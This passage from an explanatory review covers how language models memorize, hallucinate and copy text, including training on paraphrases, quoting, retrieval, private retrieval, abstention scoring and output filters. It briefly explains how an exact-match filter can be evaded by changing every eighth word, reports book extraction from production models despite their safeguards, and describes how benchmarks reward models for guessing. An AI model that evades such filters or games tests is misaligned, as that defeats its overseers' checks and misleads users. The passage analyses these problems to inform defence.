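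The explanation may be batch size. The researchers repeatedly inserted new documents into the training of OLMo 2 models. In small batches of 64, repeating an original document helped for about 20 exposures and then sharply harmed learning. With nine paraphrases in rotation, models with at least seven billion weights kept improving for about 40 exposures. In larger batches, the other text seemed to prevent this damage, so paraphrases added little, and at a batch size of 256 they made two of the models slightly worse at learning facts. Allen-Zhu and Li had used batches of 96, and Chang and colleagues had used batches of 2,048. Paraphrasing also slightly harmed a model with one billion weights.

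Explaining the material in a different way worked better than paraphrasing it. The researchers had a language model turn each of 36 recent research papers, court opinions and medical case reports into a textbook chapter, a blog post and a set of questions and answers, which they call "auxiliary views". The table shows what OLMo 2 7B learned in 100 training steps with large batches. Every version of the training used the same number of tokens about the documents. The last column gives the log probability of the exact phrase from the source, and numbers closer to zero mean higher probability.

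| Training text | Factual questions | Inference questions | Exact source phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the documents | 34.3% | 41.3% | −16.3 |
| Originals, repeated | 37.2% | 42.1% | −10.0 |
| Originals and paraphrases | 37.5% | 41.7% | −10.3 |
| Originals, paraphrases and auxiliary views | 40.3% | 49.2% | −9.6 |
| Auxiliary views only | 42.3% | 50.9% | −12.0 |

The model that saw only the auxiliary views chose the right answer most often, yet it gave the source's phrases about one seventh of the probability that the model trained on the originals did. This is consistent with learning the facts without the wording, but the study did not include an extraction test or a measure of fabrication. The gains were also modest, at eight points above a model that had not seen the documents.

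The rewriting model does not have to be strong. Across 11 generator settings, the trained model's factual accuracy ranged only from 38.5% to 40.5%, and the generator with the least knowledge of the subjects produced the most useful texts. Developers still have to check the rewrites, because the trained model can learn any errors in them. A model that never sees the original cannot learn its full wording, but it could memorize a synthetic blog post that is repeated at every training step.

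When a fact has only one source, as Marwick's trade does, auxiliary views could supply the independent wordings that the web lacks. They could also be combined with the goldfish loss, because a name excluded from the loss in one version would probably be included in another. Neither study tested that combination.

### Practising the form of the question

A model can completely fail to recall a fact it has learned if the question takes an unfamiliar form. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* reports a controlled test with invented countries and capitals. One small model first trained on 1,000 capitals written as plain statements, while another trained on the same capitals in five forms, including questions and instructions. Both then trained identically on 1,000 new capitals, all written as "The capital of X is Y."

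Both models completed statements of that kind correctly more than 99% of the time. When the prompt was a list entry, "- Capital of X:", a form neither had seen in training, the model trained only on statements was never right, and the other was right 97.7% of the time. Quadrupling the training on the new facts left the first model at zero, and the added repetition would also be expected to increase copying.

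The model already contained the missing answers. Accuracy rose from zero to 96.3% when the researchers copied the first model's internal state from just before the answer in a plain statement to the same point in the list prompt. In a version with five kinds of fact, ending the list prompt with "is" instead of a colon raised accuracy on capitals from 0.2% to 81.4%.

Paraphrasing did little to solve this problem. When the researchers gave 5% of the facts in other request forms, accuracy on lists for the remaining facts rose to 38.1%. When they gave the same share as reworded statements, accuracy reached only 0.3%. Practice also did not carry over to every form. The model that had practised five forms was right only 16.5% of the time with a possessive prompt, "X's capital is". The study used one-sentence facts and did not measure copying.

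## Quoting from memory and answering from retrieved documents

Developers could deliberately use a model's ability to recite reliable text. If the model answers in Wikipedia's own sentences, it has fewer chances to make things up, and a reader can check the answer by searching for those sentences. Developers can also base answers on documents retrieved when a user asks a question. Both methods seem to reduce hallucination but can increase copying.

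### Asking a model to quote

In *According to*, Weller, Marone and colleagues (2023) took ordinary questions and added instructions such as "Respond to this question using only information that can be attributed to Wikipedia." The model could not look anything up, so any quotation had to come from its weights.

They measured the effect with QUIP-Score, the share of a text's character n-grams (overlapping runs of *n* characters) that occur in a trusted corpus. For a text *Y* and a corpus *C*,

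$$\text{QUIP}(Y;C) = \frac{\sum_{g \in Y} \mathbb{1}_C(g)}{\text{number of } n\text{-grams in } Y}$$

where 𝟙<sub>*C*</sub>(*g*) is 1 if the n-gram *g* occurs in the corpus and 0 if it doesn't. They used runs of 25 characters, or about five words. Suppose the corpus contains the biographer's sentence about Ilse Marwick and nothing else like it:

| Answer | n-grams | Found in corpus | QUIP-Score |
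|---|---|---|---|
| Ilse Marwick repaired church clocks for eleven years before she set foot in a cave. | 59 | 59 | 100% |
| Ilse Marwick repaired ships' compasses for eleven years before she set foot in a cave. | 62 | 25 | 40% |
| She mended church clocks before she took up caving. | 27 | 0 | 0% |

The false answer scores higher than the true paraphrase because QUIP-Score measures copying, not truth. To test whether answers that copy more are also more often true, Weller and colleagues checked 50 answers by hand in each of four score ranges. Hallucinations appeared in 20% of the answers that scored below 25% (10 answers) and 6% of those that scored above 75% (3 answers). Popularity may explain part of the difference, since ChatGPT quoted more when the subjects of the question and answer often appeared together in its training data, and models are also more accurate about such subjects.

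The instruction had a modest effect. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, it raised ChatGPT's QUIP-Score from 32.8 to 37.0 and its accuracy from 32.9% to 33.9%. On TriviaQA, accuracy fell by about one percentage point. A prompt that set up a direct quote from Wikipedia lowered accuracy on Natural Questions to 27.6%. In these tests, ChatGPT answered before explaining, and the QUIP-Score covered only the explanation, so the quotations could not have helped it find the answer.

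### Training a model to quote

Quote-Tuning makes a model quote more without a special prompt. Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable by Design*, applied it in three steps:

1. They had the model write several answers to each question.
2. They ranked the answers by how much they quoted from Wikipedia, then picked two of similar length, one of which quoted clearly more.
3. They trained the model to prefer that one, using the same kind of preference penalty that ParaPO uses to discourage copying.

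The table shows the results for two versions of Llama 2 7B, a plain one for text completion and a chat version for everything else.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| QUIP-Score, question answering | 34.9 | 54.5 |
| QUIP-Score, questions from a different source | 26.8 | 41.4 |
| QUIP-Score, text completion | 25.7 | 59.2 |
| TruthfulQA, truthful and informative | 46.6% | 51.5% |
| TruthfulQA, informative | 92.0% | 89.5% |
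| MMLU | 46.4% | 45.7% |

In one example, the original model said LeBron James had won the most NBA MVP awards, with four championships, but credited Bill Russell with five awards in the same sentence. After Quote-Tuning, the model correctly named Kareem Abdul-Jabbar, who won six, in a passage that largely used Wikipedia's wording.

TruthfulQA consists of questions that tempt people to repeat common misconceptions. Zhang and colleagues think informativeness fell because the model declined to answer more often. These refusals cannot explain the whole gain in truthfulness, because the share of answers that were both truthful and informative also rose.

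### More regurgitation without more memorization

Prompting a model to quote does not change its weights, so the model memorizes nothing new. Quote-Tuning does change the weights, but it trains the model on its own answers, not on Wikipedia itself, so it rewards quotations the model could already produce.

The text-completion test suggests that the model was mostly not reciting whole passages. The model had to continue a Wikipedia passage from its first 32 tokens. Its QUIP-Score more than doubled, but its overlap with the passage's real continuation, measured by ROUGE-L, rose only from 21.8 to 23.1. Most of the added quotation must therefore have come from wording elsewhere in Wikipedia.

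Quote-Tuning could still make memorized text easier to extract, because it makes quotation more probable and some memorized passages are safe only because the model is so unlikely to generate them. Zhang and colleagues did not test extraction, but they call quoting a "double-edged sword" for privacy, since attackers might use similar training to draw out sensitive text. They want developers to reward quotation only from trusted public sources such as Wikipedia. A model trained to quote Wikipedia might also quote novels more often, but the study measured only quotation from Wikipedia.

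Quoting from memory also helps least with rare facts. If the model never memorized the sentence about Marwick, it has nothing to quote.

### How retrieval moves facts out of the weights

Retrieval grounding gives the model the text it needs at the moment it answers:

1. An embedding model turns every document in a store into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
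2. When a user asks a question, the system converts the question in the same way and finds the documents closest to it.
3. It puts those documents into the prompt with the question.
4. The language model writes its answer, with the documents available as it chooses each token.

A model usually needs to have seen a fact many times in training to answer from memory. With retrieval, one document that states the fact is enough, if the search finds it. The weights still supply the ability to read and write, which depends less on memorized text than recalling facts does. The Goodfire edit, for instance, damaged closed-book answers much more than open-book ones. A developer can also correct or delete a stored document without retraining the model.

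*Only Pay What You Must Spend* (Sun, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compared models with and without retrieval from Wikipedia on 100 questions from Natural Questions. Retrieval raised the accuracy of the small model OPT 1.3B from 31% to 60%, and that of Llama 3.1 8B from 79% to 85%. On TriviaQA, Llama's accuracy rose from 92% to 97%. Some of the remaining errors may be refusals rather than false answers. Llama probably gained less because it had already learned much of Wikipedia's content in training, so retrieval should help it more with obscure or recent facts than these results suggest.

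Even with the right document in the prompt, a model can ignore it, misread it or add details of its own. Developers therefore try to make models rely more heavily on the documents, which leads to copying.

### Copying from the documents

Flemings, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Privacy Leakage of Augmented Contextual Knowledge in Language Models*, measured copying and faithfulness in the same answers. At each step they computed the model's scores for the next token twice, once with the document in the prompt and once without it, and combined them:

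$$\text{score} = \lambda \cdot \text{score}_{\text{with document}} + (1-\lambda)\cdot \text{score}_{\text{without document}}$$

Setting λ to 1 gives the model's ordinary behaviour. A value of 0.5 halves the difference the document makes, and 1.5 exaggerates it. The researchers generated 1,000 answers of up to 50 tokens at each setting and used an automatic measure, FactKB, to score how faithful the answers were to the document. These are the results for Llama 3 8B:

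| | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries at least half copied | 0.8% | 28.5% | 42.9% |
| Faithfulness of news summaries | 69.2 | 85.6 | 87.9 |
| Medical answers at least half copied | 0% | 5.8% | 12.3% |
| Faithfulness of medical answers | 44.7 | 49.6 | 56.8 |

Faithfulness and copying rose together in both tasks, but at very different rates. Raising λ from 1 to 1.5 increased the number of heavily copied news summaries by half and improved faithfulness by only 2.3 points. The summaries also became about 10% more similar to human-written ones. *Characterizing Context Memorization and Hallucination of Language Models*, by Flemings, Zhang and colleagues, describes this gain as requiring 1.5 times as much memorization of the document. In the version of Llama 3 trained to follow instructions, faithfulness on news was already 98.3 at the ordinary setting and did not improve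 at 1.5, although the document's influence on the output grew by nearly half. If a model already follows its sources well, raising λ may increase copying without improving faithfulness.

An answer that matches a retrieved document may also have come from the model's weights. Flemings and colleagues separated the two by measuring how much the document changes the probability of each token the model produces:

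$$\text{influence} = \left|\log p(\text{token} \mid \text{document}) - \log p(\text{token} \mid \text{no document})\right|$$

If a biography raises the probability of "clocks" from 0.1 to 0.9, its influence is 2.2. If it raises the probability from 0.8 to 0.9, its influence is only 0.12. One comparison paired GPT-Neo, whose training data included medical abstracts, with an OPT model of the same size whose data did not. When given medical abstracts to answer from, GPT-Neo produced slightly more heavily copied answers (54 in 1,000 against 47), yet the abstracts influenced it less, so some of what looked like copying from the prompt was probably regurgitated training data.

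### Rewarding a model for copying its sources

In *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, Long, Wu and colleagues (2025) treat copying from documents as the goal. They began with RAGTruth, a dataset of six models' answers to 839 questions, based on supplied documents, with every unsupported word marked. Models that copied more wrote fewer unsupported words.

They measured copying in two ways. If an answer *A* contains copied fragments *f*, then

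$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_f |f|, \qquad \text{density} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_f |f|^2$$

A 20-word answer with two copied runs of five words has a coverage of 0.5 and a density of 2.5. With a single copied run of ten words, coverage stays at 0.5 but density doubles to 5.

The researchers then tried three ways of prompting models to copy. The strictest let the model only rearrange sentences from the document, the second let it add short linking phrases, and the third let it write freely and revise until it had copied enough. All three made answers more faithful than ordinary prompts did. When a language model compared the answers for distortions and false causal claims, the third method did best in three of the four models tested. Its answers were also usually easier to read, so a model can get most of the benefit without copying whole sentences.

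Long and colleagues used such answers to train models to prefer copying. With only 365 training examples, Llama 3.1 8B reached 92.6% accuracy on FaithEval, compared with 68.1% for the best rival method. The lead was about 12 points in the other two models they tested.

FaithEval tests models on passages that contradict well-known facts and gives credit for answers that follow the passage. A model trained to do this would answer that Marwick repaired church organs if that was on the retrieved page, even if it had learned about the clocks. The answer would be faithful if judged against the document but a hallucination if judged against the facts. Answering from retrieved documents is therefore only as accurate as the document store, and it copies more of the store's wording into the answers, including anything private or copyrighted.

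### Memorized text survives retrieval

Supplying documents does not stop a model from reciting its training data. In *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026) took 50,000 web passages from the Pile and measured how likely three models were to continue each one word for word, with and without a retrieved document before it. They counted a 32-token continuation as extractable if its probability was above about one in nine million.

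With 32-token prompts, adding a related document cut the number of extractable passages in Llama 3 8B from 116 to 95. With 128-token prompts, the number rose from 659 to 672. Most passages that were extractable without a document stayed extractable with one, and nearly all those that changed were close to the threshold for counting as extractable.

Adding retrieved text to the prompt made some passages much easier to extract. Given only the opening of Keats's "Ode on a Grecian Urn", Llama had about a one in 1.7 billion chance of continuing it exactly. The chance rose to about one in 6,700 with retrieved text that included a forum thread about a word for people who love silence.

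Chatbots are less prone to reciting training data than these figures suggest. When Satvaty and colleagues formatted the prompt as a conversation, measured memorization fell substantially in all three models. But that drop came from the format, and retrieval alone does little to stop a model from reciting text already in its weights. A developer who wants a model to consult a book without being able to recite it must also keep the book out of the training data or use one of the earlier measures against memorization.

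### Leaks from private stores

Companies often use retrieval for documents that no public model was trained on, such as medical records or internal emails, and the answers can leak those documents. In a test reported in *Private Retrieval Augmented Generation via Random Projection* (2026), GPT-2 leaked 13 items when it could retrieve from a store of Enron emails and none when it couldn't. Even without an attack, a system may show patients' names to users who never asked for them, as Mori, Kakizaki and colleagues (2025) point out in *Differentially Private Synthetic Text Generation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*.

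Differential privacy can limit such leaks. The guarantee has the same form as in private training, but it protects a document in the store instead of a training record. In a common design, the model predicts the next token separately from different groups of retrieved documents. The system then combines the predictions and picks a token partly at random, so no single document can change the result by much.

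This works against the main advantage of retrieval, which is that a single document can be enough to answer a question. As in private training, facts that many documents mention still reach the answer, but if only one document mentions Marwick's church clocks, the other groups outvote the group that contains it.

The results from Sun and colleagues show how much accuracy is at stake. Each figure is the share of 100 Natural Questions answered correctly.

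| | OPT 1.3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 31% | 79% |
| Ordinary retrieval | 60% | 85% |
| DPSparseVoteRAG, ε = 10 | 5% | 12% |
| MURAG, ε = 10 | 39% | 78% |
| SparsePay-RAG, ε = 1 | 40% | 83% |
| SparsePay-RAG, ε = 10 | 51% | 85% |

DPSparseVoteRAG, the oldest of the three methods, did far worse than a model with no documents. It repeatedly used up its privacy budget before finishing an answer, so many of its failures were probably missing or broken answers rather than fabrications. *Private-RAG* (2025), which introduced MURAG, reports that the method beats a model without retrieval over 100 questions at ε = 10. Sun and colleagues found the same for OPT but not for Llama.

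SparsePay-RAG, the paper's own method, uses its budget more sparingly by accepting the model's own next token when the model seems confident and consulting the documents only when it doesn't. Llama already knew most of these answers, so its score at ε = 1 is weak evidence of how well the method delivers facts from the store. OPT is the better test. Retrieval added 29 points to its score, of which SparsePay-RAG kept 9 at ε = 1 and 20 at ε = 10. In a separate test on medical conversations, the method reduced an attacker's ability to tell whether a given conversation was in the store to nearly chance level.

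Another approach extracts keywords from the documents privately and gives the model only those. *Differentially Private Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that this outperforms a model without retrieval when ε is 2 or higher. These studies measured accuracy or similarity to a reference answer, not how often the models invented something in place of a fact they could not use. The *PEARL* result that Ramesh and colleagues cite, in which private retrieval increased hallucination, is still the most direct evidence.

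### What a privacy budget covers

Reported privacy budgets can also make private retrieval look safer than it is. *From One Query to Many* (Zhang, 2026) reviews how different systems calculate these budgets. Many state the budget for a single answer, but budgets add up across answers, so 100 answers at ε = 10 may amount to ε = 1,000. As in private training, they also add up across records, so a patient with 20 records at ε = 10 may have an effective budget of 200.

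There are two ways to keep the total fixed, and both reduce accuracy. MURAG gives each document its own privacy budget and stops using it once the budget runs out, so the most useful documents become unavailable first. Mori and colleagues replace the store with a synthetic one. Their system groups documents by topic and has a language model rewrite each group under differential privacy, after which users can ask any number of questions without further privacy loss. But each synthetic text blends several documents, and any details lost in the rewriting, most likely those found in only one document, are unavailable for every later question.

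Zhang also shows that differential privacy conflicts with citing sources. Suppose a system displays Marwick's medical record as the source of an answer. If the record were not in the store, the probability of displaying it would be zero. When the record is in the store, differential privacy limits that probability to a multiple of zero plus δ, a tiny allowance for failure, so the limit is just δ. A system with this guarantee therefore almost never shows anyone an identifiable document, and users lose the easiest way to check its answers.

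### From memorized text to controlled text

Retrieval removes much of the tension for public or licensed documents. The model can use a biography without memorizing it, and when it copies a sentence, it can mark the quotation and link to the source, which helps the reader check the answer. Copying still requires the right to use the text, and publishers have also made claims over answers based on retrieved documents.

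Access control can do the same for many private documents. If a hospital's system searches only the records that a doctor may already read, it can quote them exactly, without added noise, and disclose nothing new to that doctor. The conflict returns when a system has to answer from documents that its users are not allowed to see. The designers must then decide how much a single document may affect an answer, which determines whether the system can report a fact that appears in only one document.

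Some developers are also moving retrieved knowledge back into weights, mainly for speed. *MLP Memory* (Wei, Cao and colleagues, 2025) trained an add-on module with one billion weights to imitate a retriever's predictions, so the system needs no document store. The system started answering 2.5 times faster than ordinary retrieval and improved accuracy on HaluEval, which mainly tests whether a model can recognize hallucinated text, by about 10 points for question answering and 2 for summaries. But nobody can delete a single document from such a module or cite that document as a source, and it is still unclear how much of the original wording the module can reproduce.

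## Declining to answer and blocking copied output

Developers can reduce both hallucination and regurgitation without removing anything from a model's memory. They can train the model to say "I don't know" when it would otherwise guess, and they can filter copied text out of its answers. Declining to answer has greatly reduced errors in recent models, and there is no obvious reason why it should increase copying. Filters are riskier because forcing a model to reword a true sentence can make the sentence false.

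### Why tests reward guessing

A model can get below the statistical floor on hallucination by declining to answer often enough, yet finished chatbots still guess. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to the tests that developers use to compare models. Most of these tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. If a model has a 20% chance of being right about Ilse Marwick's trade, a guess scores 0.2 points on average and "I don't know" scores none, so guessing is the better strategy whenever the model has any chance of being right. Vague but true answers also score nothing, so a model asked for a date does better on average by guessing "September 30" than by answering "sometime in autumn."

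Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, rates answers on a ten-point scale, and under its instructions an admission of ignorance may score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination.

Two OpenAI models show how misleading a ranking by accuracy can be. Kalai and colleagues give their results on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

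| | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The older model, o4-mini, ranks higher on accuracy even though it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. The newer model's error rate was 49 percentage points lower, and it lost only two points of accuracy. It recalled no more than o4-mini, and more than half of the answers it gave were still wrong.

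### A penalty for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose that each test question state a confidence threshold *t*. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's answer has probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

This is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*, so a model gains on average by answering only when its confidence is above the threshold. At *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer loses three points (the paper misprints this as two). A model that is 80% sure gains an average of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points by answering. One that is 70% sure loses an average of 0.2 points and should decline. Ordinary grading is the case *t* = 0, where wrong answers lose no points.

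With a threshold of 0.5, each wrong answer loses one point, so o4-mini scores −51 on SimpleQA and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4. The newer model now ranks first, but both would have scored higher by declining every question.

Some school exams already penalize wrong answers, as the American SAT used to. Kalai and colleagues want to add such penalties to well-known benchmarks, including coding tests, because developers will keep rewarding guesses if only a few specialist hallucination tests penalize them. Retrieval does not remove the problem, since guessing still raises a model's score whenever its search finds nothing useful.

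However, a scoring rule only changes the incentive. The model also needs a signal for when it is likely to be wrong, and chatbot training can make its confidence less reliable.

### Training a model to check its answers

One way to obtain that indication is to see whether a model gives the same answer after approaching the fact from another direction. Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, trained models to do this with a method called VeriFY. They built the training examples as follows:

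1. The model answers a trivia question.
2. A larger model writes a checking question about the same fact. For Marwick's trade, it might ask which cave explorer once repaired church clocks.
3. The model answers the checking question without seeing its first answer.
4. It answers the original question again, this time with the checking question and its answer in the prompt.
5. A judge model compares the two answers to the original question. If they agree, the example ends with the answer, and if they conflict, it ends with an abstention.

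The researchers kept only examples in which the model was either right and consistent or wrong and inconsistent. After training on these, the model writes out the whole check itself before it answers or declines. Many of the examples contain false answers, so the researchers excluded those answers from the training penalty, just as the goldfish loss excludes some tokens.

The table shows results for Gemma 2 9B on TriviaQA. Knowledge probing trains a model to decline questions it previously got wrong. Self-consistency has the model answer several times and decline if the answers disagree. The last two columns apply the penalties Kalai and colleagues proposed to these results, in points per 100 questions.

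| | Correct | Wrong | Score at *t* = 0.75 | Score at *t* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 77.0% | 22.0% | 11 | −121 |
| Knowledge probing | 64.3% | 6.9% | 44 | 2 |
| Self-consistency | 74.0% | 11.3% | 40 | −28 |
| VeriFY | 74.7% | 10.0% | 45 | −15 |

VeriFY cut wrong answers by 12 percentage points and correct ones by only 2.3. It declined 4.5% of questions that the original model had answered correctly, but made up about half of that loss by getting other questions right.

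Which method is best depends on how heavily errors are penalized. The original model scores best if errors carry no penalty, VeriFY is narrowly best at a threshold of 0.75, and the more cautious knowledge probing is best at 0.9. Kalai and colleagues therefore want tests to state the threshold, so that a model could adjust its caution to each test. None of these four was instructed to do this.

VeriFY was less effective on harder questions. On HotpotQA, whose questions often require combining several facts, the share of Gemma's answers that were correct rose from 44% to 54%, so nearly half were still wrong. The training examples also have to reflect which questions the model being trained can answer. When Altinisik and colleagues trained Gemma 2 9B on examples generated by a Qwen model, Gemma declined only 1.5% of TriviaQA questions.

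### Falsehoods that training reinforces

Other kinds of training can make models decline less often. In reinforcement learning, a model writes its reasoning and an answer, and the training program rewards it if the answer is correct. The reward makes the entire text more probable, including any false statements in the reasoning. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, give the example of a model that places Mount Everest in Arizona, retracts the claim and then correctly names Everest as the answer.

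Researchers trained six open models on trivia questions and on questions about a collection of articles and stories. They took false statements from reasoning that had led to correct answers and turned each into a multiple-choice question with the falsehood as one option. They then tracked how often the models chose the false option as training continued.

Models chose falsehoods 4.83 percentage points more often after training had rewarded those falsehoods, but only 0.17 points more often when the falsehoods came from questions left out of training. Retracting a false statement made almost no difference. When "None of the above" was an option, models chose it 7.23 points less often once training had rewarded the falsehood. The effect was strongest for the hardest questions, and the falsehoods did not fade during a second pass through the data.

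Picking a falsehood from a list differs from stating it in an answer, but the models also assigned the false statements a higher probability when given only the question. The effect on any one falsehood is small, but between 25% and 55% of the sentences in the models' reasoning contained a falsehood. "Memorize" in the paper's title refers to learning a false claim, and the study did not test whether models could repeat the original wording.

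Excluding false statements from the training penalty, as VeriFY does, might help. The VeriFY results don't clearly support this, because a version of Gemma 2 9B trained without the exclusion gave fewer wrong answers (6.6%) as well as fewer correct ones (70.5%). Developers would also have to find the false sentences in very long reasoning. Atmakuru and Goyal warn that penalizing every false statement could discourage models from trying out and rejecting ideas, a process that helps them with mathematics.

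### How current models score

AA-Omniscience tests factual recall and penalizes errors. Models answer difficult questions on subjects such as law, health and software without access to the web. The score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is equivalent to a confidence threshold of 0.5. Artificial Analysis (2025), the company that runs the test, reported that even the best models scored only slightly above zero when the test appeared in November 2025.

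Scores have since risen a great deal. The table combines an earlier ranking from Artificial Analysis with autumn 2026 results from its *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which dropped questions that had become too easy. The shares of wrong and declined answers are approximations derived from the published scores.

| | Questions | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
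| Gemini 3 Pro | Original | 56% | 40% | 4% | 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Original | 55% | 22% | 23% | 33 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | v1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | v1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 |

The two Gemini 3 models answered the same set of questions, and the later model's wrong-answer rate was 18 points lower, but its recall was no better. Gemini 4 Carbon answered only about one question in 20 wrongly, even though its set was harder. It may have better recall than the earlier models, but these figures can't show that because the questions were different.

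Claude Fable 5.1 recalled the most and guessed more. Compared with Gemini 4 Carbon, it gave about nine more correct answers and 17 more wrong ones per 100 questions. Carbon is therefore the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a correct one does good.

Developers can also make a model answer more often. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as Fable 5.1, declined less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5. It gave more correct answers and more wrong ones, and its net score stayed about the same.

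Published "hallucination rates" can't be compared directly because they use different denominators. Artificial Analysis divides wrong answers by all responses that are not fully correct, including refusals. By that measure, Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 11% and Fable 5.1's is about 69%, although Fable is wrong on only 22% of the questions. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) gives a much lower figure for Carbon, presumably as a share of all questions.

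Abstention now seems to count in at least one prominent general ranking, as Kalai and colleagues had hoped. In *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Artificial Analysis attributes that model's rise on its own overall intelligence index partly to fewer hallucinations. Hallucination remains a practical problem, though. Voss reports that by June 2026 a public tracker had found 1,598 US court cases involving citations fabricated by AI, up from about 200 a year earlier. Wider use of AI and closer checking by courts could both have contributed to the increase.

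Neither SimpleQA nor AA-Omniscience measures copying. Declining a question does not itself make a model recite more or less. A cautious model will still answer questions about well-documented subjects, where it is most likely to have memorized text.

### How an output filter works

A filter deals with copying directly by comparing a model's output with an index of protected text. A simple version might work like this:

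1. The developer cuts every protected text into overlapping runs of eight words and stores them in an index.
2. Each time the model is about to add a word, the filter looks up the run of eight words that would result.
3. If the run is in the index, the filter either stops the answer or rejects the new word and makes the model choose another.

Suppose the index contains the biography of Ilse Marwick, and the model begins to recite "Ilse Marwick repaired church clocks for eleven years before she set foot in a cave." The first seven words pass. The eighth, "years", would complete a run of words copied from the index, so the filter rejects it. If the model's next choice is "months", the sentence becomes false.

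The filter also doesn't block the rest of the copied sentence. The sentence has 15 words, so every run of eight words in it includes "years". Once that word has changed, no run matches, and the model can recite the remaining seven words exactly. A model could reproduce a whole book without triggering this filter by changing every eighth word, leaving 88% of the words unchanged.

Near copies are common in extraction tests, so a filter that checks only for exact matches may miss a large share of the copying. A looser filter would catch more near copies, but it would also block more text that merely resembles a protected passage.

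Even exact matching can block text that nobody copied. "The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power" is eight words long. If one protected news article contains the name, the filter will reject "Power" in every answer that uses the full name, and the model will have to call the department something else. Matching only longer runs would avoid this but would also let longer copies through. If the filter matched runs of 50 words, a model could recite 49 words at a time.

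### Filters and false quotations

The harm from a forced change depends on the word. Replacing "before" with "until" would not change the facts of Marwick's history, but replacing "clocks" with "organs" would. In a direct quotation, even a synonym that preserves the meaning is an error.

In the ParaPO experiments, training against copying nearly wiped out Llama's recall of famous quotations, which gives some idea of the damage a filter could do. A filter that covers only certain books would do less damage because it wouldn't block most old poems. A developer could measure a filter's effect by running the same factual questions and requests for quotations with it on and off, then counting wrong answers and altered quotations separately from refusals.

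Stopping the answer avoids these false statements, but the user may lose a correct and useful quotation. A developer could instead check the finished answer for copied text before showing it. If the filter found a match, the model could paraphrase the passage or cut it to a short, marked quotation. The paraphrase might still contain a mistake, but the model would not have to swap a word in the middle of a sentence.

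OpenAI uses a filter to block regurgitation of protected books and news articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). In March 2026, a judge ordered the company to hand over 88 million output logs from before it introduced the filter. The filter probably makes regurgitation rarer in later logs than in the underlying model's unfiltered output.

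Like a system prompt that controls copying, a filter leaves the memorized text in the model. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recovered most of the text of some books from commercial models despite the models' safeguards, though most attempts recovered a tenth of a book or less.

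## When separating facts from wording satisfies copyright and privacy law

Copyright protects an author's wording but not the facts the author reports. Anyone may repeat a biographer's discovery that the cave explorer Ilse Marwick once repaired church clocks, but reprinting the chapter about it generally requires permission. A correct paraphrase of the biography therefore avoids both hallucination and unlawful copying. Privacy law can protect the fact itself, so paraphrasing may not be enough to comply with it.

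OpenAI relies heavily on the rule about facts in its *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), which it filed on September 4 in the New York lawsuits brought by The New York Times and four other news groups. "Nobody owns facts," the company argues, "just as nobody owns language, grammar, or style." In April 2025, the judge, Sidney Stein, had already rejected the publishers' claim that ChatGPT infringes their copyright by summarizing the facts in their articles, but he let much of the case continue, according to IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025).

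The rule applies to a model's answers, but it doesn't settle whether the developer was allowed to copy the articles for training. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that the publishers want the court to find infringement at five separate stages, including acquisition and training. OpenAI's defence is fair use, a US doctrine that allows some copying without permission, depending on its purpose, the kind of work, the amount copied and the effect on the work's market. The publishers' experts say that ChatGPT replaces news content by satisfying readers' demand for information. Even a perfect paraphrase would satisfy that demand. OpenAI replies that copyright doesn't compensate anyone for sales lost to unprotected facts.

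Paraphrase is riskier with fiction, because the author invented the "facts" of the story. A group of novelists and the Authors Guild are also suing OpenAI, partly over ChatGPT's summaries of their books. OpenAI compared these with the news summaries Stein had allowed, according to Loeb & Loeb's *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025). But Stein held that a reasonable jury could find both the book summaries and a proposed sequel to George R. R. Martin's series substantially similar to the originals, as Particle News' *Judge lets authors' download and output claims proceed against OpenAI* reports. He didn't decide whether they infringe. A detailed retelling of every chapter may not be safe even if it copies no sentence, though a single sentence about how a novel ends probably is.

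### When only the exact words will do

For some requests, a paraphrase is the wrong answer. Whether the model can lawfully give the right one depends on the text.

| Request | What counts as correct | Does copyright usually apply? | Lawful ways to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marwick's trade | The fact, in any wording | No | Paraphrase |
| A section of a statute | The exact words | No | Quote in full |
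| A poem by Keats | The exact words | No, it has expired | Quote in full |
| A famous line from a recent novel | The exact words | Yes, but the law often allows short quotations | Quote briefly and name the source |
| The lyrics of a recent song | The exact words | Yes | Get a licence, quote a short extract or decline |
| A summary of a recent novel | The plot, in new words | Partly | Summarize briefly |

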